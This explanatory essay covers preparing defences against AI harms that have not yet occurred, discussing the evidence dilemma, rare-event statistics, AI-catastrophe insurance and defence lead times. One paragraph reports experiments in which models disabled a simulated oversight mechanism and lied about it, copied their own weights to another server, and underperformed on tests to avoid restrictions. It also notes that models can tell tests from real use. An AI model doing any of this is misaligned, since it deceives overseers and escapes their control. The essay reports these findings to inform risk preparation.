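# Preparing defences against AI harms that have not yet occurred

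## The problem of preparing for a harm nobody has seen

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes some of the harms that people once only feared. Other feared harms have never happened, but people in government, research and industry are trying to prepare for them. They have far less evidence to work from than people dealing with harms that have already occurred.

Victims reported 22,364 AI-related scams to the FBI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Voice clones, invented social-media profiles and forged identity documents are now familiar methods. The figures are rough. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks they may be too low, and that it could confirm AI's part in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. Even so, a bank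 that wants to stop voice-clone fraud has plenty of cases to study, and it can compare next year's losses with this year's to see whether its new checks worked.

An AI-enabled pandemic is an outbreak that someone starts on purpose with a pathogen that an AI system helped them design or make. No such outbreak is known to have happened as of December 2026, so there are no victims to count and no way to compare a country that had a defence with one that didn't. People argue from indirect evidence instead, and they reach different conclusions. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats the recent creation of new viruses with AI as a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone shows that an AI-enabled weapon works. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review reports in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) that quite a few scientists think present measures are enough.

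The pandemic is an example of an unprecedented harm, meaning a kind of harm that has not yet happened and so has no record of past cases. A defence is anything that prevents, blocks or limits a harm, or speeds recovery from it. Defences against a pandemic could include software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, a stockpile of antiviral drugs, a rule about who may use a risky biological model, and an agency that watches for outbreaks.

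A defence's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it is in use where people need it. For an antiviral, that includes the time between the drug working in a laboratory and clinics having doses. People preparing defences have to compare lead times with AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The choice of level matters, because an AI that can guide a beginner through growing a virus may arrive years before or after one that can run a company. Timelines often refer to transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. Forecasts of its arrival differ widely. If a defence takes five years and the danger is three years away, people will be without that defence for two years, however good it is.

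### Which feared harms have happened

Many harms from AI are already on record. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection built mostly from news reports, held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses when Hoffmann (2025) analysed it in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. From a close study of over 200 incidents, Hoffmann derived six ways in which AI leads to harm, then checked them against 200 incidents drawn at random. The three intentional ones are building systems to do harm, misusing ordinary systems, and attacking AI systems. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of the people supervising it, and the use of a system in a setting where its normal operation hurts someone. Such a classification helps match remedies to harms. Better security, for instance, reduces misuse but does not prevent harm from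 a system that is working as intended.

Besides fraud, the harms that have clearly happened include sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, cites a ten-country poll in which 2.2% of respondents said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. It also finds that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns.

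Other harms have appeared only in tests or on a small scale. Most of the evidence about loss of control is of this kind. Bengio and colleagues use that term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. In one experiment, researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Some models have scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues add that such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or was discovered, and that it remains unclear how far it points to more serious behaviour.

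Biology has a similar partial precedent. Researchers used an AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, but the virus infects bacteria, not people. Mass unemployment may be another harm that has only partly appeared. National studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect of AI on total employment by late 2025, while several others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

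Two of the most serious harms people fear, a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI and a real loss of control, have not yet happened. Experts disagree about whether loss of control could ever happen. Some think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the trouble first. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked those abilities, partly because AI agents could not work alone for long. That reason weakened quickly. They said agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but by December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

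Whether a harm counts as having occurred depends on how it is described. AI-assisted cyberattacks have happened, but no known AI-assisted attack has cut off a whole country's power for weeks. Someone who classes both as "cyber" will overestimate what the record covers. Hoffmann finds that, to date, the risk of harm has been only weakly related to a model's capability, and that many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. This is a good reason not to regulate only the most powerful models, but it is poor evidence about a harm that requires abilities no past system had, because such a harm could not have entered the database.

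### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because AI abilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. If governments act early, they may adopt measures that are useless or harmful and then be stuck with them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

More effort would only partly remove the causes of the delay. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers keep much of what they know private. In biology, the most informative experiment would compare how far people get towards a weapon with and without an AI's help, but running it could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Several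 of the earlier studies were small, and newer models soon made them out of date.

Rules written early can become outdated or block useful work. Some rules use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need extra care. Developers then found that they could make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a threshold on training does not measure. A broad ban on AI tools that find software flaws would hinder defenders, who need the same tools to fix the flaws.

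Waiting for evidence of danger is risky with open-weight models, for example, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such a model if the evidence emerges a year after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on a company's servers.

Advocates of early action rightly note that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, though slowly, while nobody can undo a pandemic. But irreversibility alone is not enough reason to prepare for a disaster, because a great many imaginable disasters are irreversible and there isn't enough money or attention to prepare for them all. A precaution that delays medical research may also lead to deaths, though less visible ones. People also disagree about how much proof to require before acting, and both sides can cite past mistakes.

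Several developers have already acted without proof of danger. In 2025 they released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They gave up fairly little by doing so, since a company can loosen a filter later if it turns out to be unnecessary.

### Why steering gets harder as knowledge improves

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem before modern AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his short version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

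Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. This adds to the evidence dilemma, because waiting to learn more about a harm also reduces the power to act on what is learned.

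Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage before they fix it. Croy objects that this approach still requires prediction. Being able to correct course costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, one has to guess how bad the mistakes will be. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have known how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees. Nobody in 1990 could predict everything about the electric car, but people could predict far more about it than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. When little is known, Croy would pursue several lines of development at once and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

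For unprecedented harms, Collingridge's advice to make decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily applies better to the defence than to the danger itself. A pandemic would reveal a mistake slowly and only after serious harm, whereas a government can try a screening rule or a research grant, check whether it works, and drop it if it doesn't.

Later experience has also been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some four decades of environmental and safety problems and finds many that societies managed well. Control was easier where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, and where a few competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment and could build in several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. Control was harder where the way of doing harm was newly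 discovered, where the risk depended on how people behaved, or where the technology was too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. The article gives AI as an example of that last difficulty.

The two gravest AI fears differ in how much preparers can borrow from existing defences. An AI-designed virus would still have to spread from person to person, and public health agencies know a lot about interrupting that. Loss of control has no such familiar mechanism, so preparers have less to copy.

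An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives four conditions under which thinking ahead is worthwhile despite poor foresight: the technology is advancing fast, discoveries can reach wide use quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence those outcomes beforehand. It argues that AI meets all four, though it concedes that the speed of adoption is contested. It also acknowledges that talk of future dangers can feed the industry's hype and draw attention from people whom AI is hurting now, and that the forecasting record is bad. Some commentators expected AI-made content to wreck democratic institutions on its own, but its effects in the 2024 elections were more modest. The essay therefore proposes asking which hazards a plausible extension of today's systems would create in institutions like today's, instead of trying to predict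 how everything will turn out. That limit is sensible, but it offers little help in preparing for AI far beyond today's systems.

### Three reasons a harm may be absent

A harm that has not happened may be impossible, it may be possible but yet to occur, or existing defences may be stopping it. From outside, these cases look the same because nothing happens in any of them.

If the harm is impossible, money spent on a defence is wasted and would be better spent on research that could show the harm is impossible. Some experts make a weaker claim about AI and biological weapons, arguing that novices still cannot get the equipment and materials or carry out the procedures, whatever a chatbot explains to them. This barrier may not hold for other people or at a later time, so someone has to keep checking it.

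If a harm is possible but has not yet occurred, the period before it arrives can be used to build defences, and how much of that period is needed depends on how long the defences take to build. The absence of harm so far may also be luck. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that a low death toll does not prove that rare disasters are being managed well, since a few decades may be too short to tell.

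If defences are working, the right response is to keep, fund and test them, but this is politically awkward because their benefit is invisible. The Knight essay gives the example of researchers who warned early that machine-learning systems for making decisions about people would discriminate against minorities, proposed fixes and argued against using the worst systems. The harm so far has been smaller than their warnings might have suggested. The essay argues that it would be a mistake to conclude that they had exaggerated, because their work helped to keep the harm down. That is plausible, but anyone whose forecast failed could say the same, so the claim needs evidence of what the defence stopped.

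Aviation investigators track the many small failures that never became crashes. For AI and biology, the nearest equivalent is Anthropic's September 2026 report. The company described five cases of research with its Claude models that could have aided the development of biological weapons, and it banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Earlier examples of biological misuse had mostly come from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases make it harder to believe that nobody would try, but they do not settle why the harm has not occurred. The users may have been going to fail anyway, the bans may have stopped them, or they may have moved to another model and need more time. More than one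 explanation can be true at once. For example, novices may be unable to make a biological weapon, while safeguards stop some of the experts who could.

People preparing for a harm have to act without knowing which explanation is true, and they face several decisions in roughly this order. They first estimate how likely the harm is, with no past cases to count. If it is likely enough to matter, they estimate how soon it could come and whether any defence can be ready by then. Next they choose which defences to build first, and decide what evidence should be enough to make a government or a company act. Once the dangerous ability exists, they have to work out how to get the defence into use before the ability spreads.

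## Estimating the chance of a harm with no past cases

As far as anyone knows, an AI-enabled pandemic has never happened. This is evidence that the chance of one is low, but weaker evidence than it seems, and basic statistics can show how weak.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a harm has the same chance p of happening every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run that long would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

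p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a long record of n cases contains no harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of harm per case is very close to 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, but only for series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3%.

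ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so by December 2026 chatbots had been widely used for four years without a known AI catastrophe. With n = 4, the bound is about 53% a year. The shortcut gives 75%, but four years is far too few for it to be accurate. A harm with a 20% chance of occurring each year would have about a 41% chance of not occurring in four years, so four years without it would be unsurprising even if the danger is large.

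The bound only rules out high values. For a best guess, many people use a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of the harm next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without it.

| Clean years | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

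The 17% comes more from Laplace's starting assumption than from the four years of data. His rule treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before there are any data, which amounts to a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares this with other starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, and finds that they give very different estimates when the event has never occurred. After four years without a catastrophe, one common alternative gives 10% and another gives zero.

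One recommendation is to start from whatever else is known. For example, an old contrast agent (a substance that makes medical scans clearer) causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is twelve times the old risk and unreasonable as a best guess. If the analyst starts from the old agent's risk and judges that the new one is very unlikely to be five times as bad, the estimate is 0.022%. But this method requires a comparable case with a known risk. The nearest comparisons for an AI-enabled pandemic are ordinary bioterrorism and natural outbreaks, and people disagree about how far either applies.

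Using the upper bound as a precaution can also make a harm look less likely. The newborn daughter of one of the three, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the best estimate of that rate. A laboratory that deliberately assumes a high false-alarm rate for its misuse monitoring would make the same mistake and dismiss real alarms too readily.

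### Why four different years are not four trials

The calculations so far treat each year as a repeated trial of the same thing. That is roughly right for a surgical technique but clearly wrong for AI, because the systems change so much from year to year. If only last year's systems resemble next year's, then n is 1, the bound is 95% and Laplace's rule gives 33%. If next year's systems are different enough from all earlier ones, there is no relevant record at all. Developers also add safeguards, so not every change increases the danger, but changes in safeguards make earlier years just as hard to use as evidence.

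Counting conversations instead of years doesn't change the bound for next year. If people hold N conversations over four years without a catastrophe, the bound on the chance per conversation is 3/N, which is tiny. But at the same rate of use they will hold another N/4 conversations next year, so the bound for the year is still 53%.

A long record without a harm can be strong evidence that the harm is unlikely, if the danger has stayed the same. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits cover asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers nobody has thought of, provided that they have not become more dangerous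 over that time. The researchers say they can offer no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as biological warfare.

### Records that only survivors can read

A clean record can also understate the chance of a catastrophe that could kill everyone, because only survivors can examine the record. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates it with a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would have a one in ten chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, about 500 would have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 would survive one. Historians would find an eruption in the past of only 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, or 9%, which understates the true chance by a factor of 5.5. If the event always killed everyone, no surviving world's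 record could contain one, however common it was.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is also evidence. In the volcano example the true chance is fixed at 50%, so the historians can learn nothing about it from having survived. In real life the chance is unknown, and a world that has lasted a long time is more likely to be one where such events are rare. Thomas finds that this cancels the understatement, so the historical frequency is a fair guide. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach a similar result for human extinction with a different argument. If the danger had been very high, the species that survived would mostly have developed science early and would have a short history, but ours is long. In their simplest model, the correction always less than doubles the bound. It becomes severe only if intelligence takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop,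 which they find implausible.

Thomas's argument looks right, but it makes little difference to most estimates of AI risk. Survivorship can hide past cases of a harm only if the harm kills nearly everyone, so the dispute matters for a loss of control that ends in extinction but hardly at all for a pandemic that kills ten million people. Even without a correction for survivorship, four years without extinction are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

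### Splitting the harm into steps

Since the historical record provides so little evidence, analysts often break the harm into steps that all have to happen, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. The numbers below are invented and describe one route to an AI-enabled pandemic in a single year.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A group with money and some training tries to make a pandemic pathogen with AI's help | 20% | 20% |
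| It gets past the model's safeguards to help it could not have found elsewhere | 30% | 6% |
| It makes a pathogen that works | 10% | 0.6% |
| The pathogen gets out and spreads widely | 30% | 0.18% |

The result is about 1 in 560. Each figure has to be conditional on the steps before it. For example, a group that can defeat a model's safeguards is probably more skilled than the average group, so it also has a better than average chance of succeeding in the laboratory. An analyst who uses the average figure will get a result that is too low. The chain also covers only one route to the harm. An accidental release from a laboratory working on AI-designed viruses would need its own chain, and the analyst would then add the totals for the separate routes.

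Errors in the four guesses multiply. If all four are too low by a factor of two, the true answer is 2.9%, sixteen times higher, and if all four are too high by the same factor, it is 0.011%. Independent errors partly cancel, so four twofold errors typically combine into about a fourfold one. But a single analyst's errors tend to be in the same direction, because someone who underrates AI models will underrate them at every step where a model helps.

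The chain of probabilities is still useful because it shows which steps evidence could help estimate and which steps defences could make less likely. An uplift trial, a controlled test of how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, can replace part of the guesswork at one step with a measurement. If screening DNA orders halves the chance that a group makes a working pathogen, it also halves the estimated chance of harm by that route.

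### Asking experts

Most of the figures in such a chain come from asking experts. Risk managers commonly have to rely on contested, imprecise probabilities obtained this way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before the 1986 launch without any large trials to draw on.

A forecast can also be combined with the observed record. Suppose one expert's forecast is given the same weight as 100 years of observation with one catastrophe, and another's the same weight as five years with one catastrophe. Their starting estimates are 1% and 20% a year. After four years without a catastrophe, the estimates should be 1 in 104 (just under 1%) and 1 in 9 (about 11%). They still differ more than tenfold, and after four more years without a catastrophe they would differ about eightfold.

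Nobody can score a forecaster on catastrophes that haven't happened, so it is hard to know which expert to trust. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests partially checking a method by comparing any predictions it makes about smaller, more common disasters with what occurred. For example, an expert on AI-enabled blackouts could forecast next year's minor intrusions into power companies. Accurate forecasts would be some reason to trust the expert, though the skill may not carry over to an attack that needs abilities no past attacker had.

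### Pricing AI disasters like terrorism

Insurers faced a similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when terrorism seemed uninsurable. In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims. Above a threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the programme gets figures for attacks that have never occurred. Once a year the US Treasury writes up an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the coordinates, the kinds of buildings affected and an assumption that cloud service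 returns within a week. Insurers estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims. All but the smallest have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The estimate for one modelled attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors propose that the government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. They expect it to calm people as well as alarm them, since underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible scenarios.

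The Treasury's exercise asks insurers to estimate the loss if the attack happens, but not how likely the attack is. Pricing the risk requires both. For example, an event with a 1-in-500 chance each year and a cost of $200 billion has an expected cost of $400 million a year. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), describes a way to estimate both. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters gives each a probability and a range of losses. The separation matters because people can mistake a vivid story for evidence that it will come true. In the paper's mathematical model, catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total is the sum of these losses. Repeating this process lets the teams identify events that nobody had imagined and at least try to price them.

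Underwriters would still have to estimate probabilities, and EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data on AI incidents. It also reports that insurers often doubt that they could cover large losses, and that OpenAI has been unable to buy as much cover as it might need. Carpenter and colleagues answer that much of the work would be familiar, because a pandemic or a huge cyberattack does similar damage whether or not AI helped to cause it. That similarity would help insurers estimate the size of the losses, but not how likely they are. Carpenter and colleagues also point to the terrorism insurance market that has grown up since 2001. This market shows that insurers will sell such cover when the government backs them, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

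Other schemes would use prices to change developers' behaviour. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would cover AI disasters and charge developers according to the risk they create. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, on which a developer would pay investors more if it scored badly on an independent safety index. These schemes also need a probability, because somebody would have to decide how much extra risk a bad score represents. None of them works for extinction, because nobody would be left to make or receive payments.

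### When the model itself may be wrong

Some estimates come out extremely small, and those deserve a particular kind of suspicion. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

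Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

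Serious flaws in expert analyses are not that rare, even when the experts are careful and the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

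The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that part of the safety case had relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for observation selection. They offered a corrected bound, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objected that the correction also contained a fundamental error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was below 10^-40. The problems with the earlier estimates mean that this number can't be taken at face value, though they don't mean that the earlier collider was dangerous.

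Extra uncertainty can move an estimate either way, but it should usually raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost every other value is higher. Similarly, doubts about an argument that catastrophe is 99.9% certain should lower that estimate. In between, doubts may have little effect. A one-in-a-million correction makes almost no difference to a risk estimated at 10%. In the invented pandemic example, if there is a 5% chance that the chain has missed something important, and the true risk in that case is 2%, the total rises from 0.18% to about 0.27%. This argument is therefore a good reply to someone who says that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible, but it doesn't justify adding a few percentage points to every estimate.

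A conclusion that something is safe is more reliable when separate arguments support it, since all of them would have to fail for it to be wrong. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy stars that we can still see. Arguments about AI are often less independent than these. For example, people argue that novices lack the knowledge to make a biological weapon and that they lack the practical skill, but the same improved model might supply some of both.

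### Numbers that look more exact than they are

Many people distrust such estimates. A figure such as 0.18% looks like a measurement, and readers may repeat it long after forgetting that it rests on four guesses. *Dark Speculation* raises the deeper problem that when analysts cannot even list what might go wrong, it is unclear what their probabilities refer to. Both objections are fair, and both are good reasons to publish a range along with the guesses behind it.

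Even when a harm has no past cases, it is worth estimating its chance. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues, there is no alternative to rough probabilities when a choice cannot be avoided and doing nothing is one of the options. In an invented example, a defence costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The defence pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A government may turn it down because it doubts that the defence would work, or because it has better uses for the money. But if it accepts those figures and decides the defence is not worth the cost, it is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 5,000, even if nobody has made an explicit estimate.

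The same calculation shows how precise an estimate has to be. The invented pandemic chain gave estimates from 0.011% to 2.9%, a range far too wide for setting an insurance premium. But nearly all of that range is above 0.02%, the break-even chance for the $100 million defence, so the defence looks worth buying even to someone who has no idea where in the range the true chance lies. If the defence cost $10 billion a year, the break-even chance would be 2%. Most of the range would be below that, and the case for buying would depend on the guesses at the top end.

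## Working out whether a defence can be ready in time

A defence can be well worth its price and still be useless because it comes too late.

### Adding up the delays

Count everything in years from today. Let d be the delay before anyone starts, b the time it takes to build the defence, r the time it takes to get the finished defence into use, and T the time until the danger arrives. The defence is in time if

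d + b + r < T

The lead time for a defence is the time it takes to decide on it, develop it and deploy it. For example, a government might spend two years deciding whether to fund a new antiviral, developers four years getting it through trials, and factories and clinics another year making and stocking the doses. The drug would be ready in seven years, which is a year too late if the danger is six years away. The government could avoid this delay by deciding within a few months. It could also pay for the factory while the trials are still running, and accept that it would lose the money if the drug failed.

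Engineers can usually estimate the build time, b, at least roughly. The delay before starting depends on politics and is easy to leave out, but it can decide whether the defence is ready in time. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) examines whether Bitcoin and Ethereum can replace their digital signatures before a quantum computer can forge them. In its model, if the two networks start in 2026, they finish between about 2029 and 2031, well before a quantum computer that arrives as early as 2035. They fail only if they wait until about 2033 to start and the quantum computer also arrives early. The study concludes that the obstacle is governance, not technical capacity. That conclusion depends on the 2035 date, which covers only quantum computers and not other ways of breaking a signature.

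How much deployment counts as enough also matters. A stockpile with half its doses protects roughly half as many people as a full one. But if only half of the companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the other half, so the screening may stop almost nobody. For a defence like that, r runs until nearly everyone has adopted it.

### Secrets that have to outlast the code

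The calculation for encryption needs an extra term, because an attack can begin before the attacker is able to finish it. Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key, and most of the kinds in use today rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. An eavesdropper can copy an encrypted message now and keep it until somebody can decrypt it. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting data in this way and waiting for AI to improve. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that they are waiting for quantum computers, but the risk to the owner of a copied message is the same in both cases.

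The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave the best-known version of the timing test for this problem. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time would have to change before the rest. Under the rule now called Mosca's inequality, there is trouble if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to change to a new system, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the old one. The last message under the old system goes out Y years from now and has to stay secret for X years after that, so the old code has to hold for X + Y years.

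Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and needs seven years to change its systems, and someone will break the old code in twelve. The hospital finishes five years before the code breaks, so it passes the ordinary test, but it fails Mosca's because 10 + 7 is more than 12. The messages it sends in the first two years are safe, since they will no longer need to be secret when the code breaks. The messages it sends in the next five years are exposed, because an eavesdropper will be able to read them while they still matter. In this example, X + Y − Z equals the number of years of exposed messages.

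If X alone is more than Z, even an instant change would come too late to protect some of the messages already sent. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms Standardization and Performance Analysis* (2022) treats everything sent under vulnerable codes since 1994 as open to exposure, because the method for breaking them dates from that year. This overstates the harm, because an old message can do harm only if someone kept a copy and its contents still matter when the code is broken.

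Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, leave more time to prepare. A forger needs the code-breaking machine at the time of the forgery, so X is close to zero for most signatures and the ordinary test is enough.

Most AI harms have no equivalent of X either, because a future attacker cannot cause harm in the past. The nearest equivalent is information that nobody can take back once it is published, such as a laboratory method or the weights of an open model. If the defence is to control access to this information, it has to be in place before publication, which may be long before anyone can misuse the information.

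### Replacing the date with a distribution

Both tests need an arrival date, and for an unprecedented harm nobody has one. What a planner can have is a spread of dates with a probability attached to each. If F(t) is the chance that the danger arrives within t years, the chance that the defence is in time is

1 − F(d + b + r)

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates when transformative AI might arrive. He uses the term for AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals went wrong and is also doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a hundred years.

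| Years until the defence is in use, including any delay | Chance that transformative AI comes first | Chance that the defence is in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |

Under Ord's forecast, a five-year defence begun now has about an 80% chance of being ready in time. If it begins seven years later, it will be finished twelve years from now, and the chance drops to about 50%, a loss of a little over four percentage points for each year of delay. The forecast spreads the next 40 points over 88 years, so once the finish date is more than twelve years away, each further year of delay lowers the chance by less than half a point on average. Starting a year late therefore lowers the chance much more for a defence that could be finished within ten years than for one that will take several decades.

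Waiting can look less risky than it is. A government might wait seven years, find that transformative AI has not arrived, and recalculate its chance of having a defence ready in time. If Ord's probability rises evenly between the fifth year and the twelfth, there was about a 29% chance that the AI would arrive during the wait. In the other 71% of cases, a five-year defence started then has a 70% chance of being ready in time, which seems only slightly worse than the original 80%. The 70% figure is correct, but it leaves out the cases in which the AI arrived during the wait.

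The lead time is uncertain too. If a defence is equally likely to take three years or twelve, its chance of being in time is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. The AI progress that brings a danger closer could also speed up work on the defence. That progress would probably help more with design and software than with approvals, factories and the replacement of old equipment, so r may shrink less than b.

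Cryptographers have made the same change to Mosca's inequality. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) starts from how far a technology still has to improve before it can break a code. If it must improve by a factor G, and it improves at a rate r a year in normal times (here r is a growth rate, not deployment time), and AI speeds up the research by a factor A, the wait is

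ln(G) / (A × r)

In a hypothetical example, a machine that has to become 1,000 times better and doubles in quality every year will take about ten years. It will take five years if AI doubles the speed of research, and just over three if AI triples that speed. An analyst who doesn't know how much AI will speed up research can put in a range of values and get a range of dates.

The same study holds that any chance of arrival within the period of secrecy makes it rational to change systems today. That is too strong, because a one-in-a-million chance might not justify the expense of changing systems and the risk of introducing new faults. *GAUGE* (2026) treats the decision as a question of when to stop waiting. The best policy is to start once the chance of arrival passes a threshold that depends on the cost of changing systems and on how long the data must stay secret. If the arrival date were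 certain, this rule would reduce to Mosca's.

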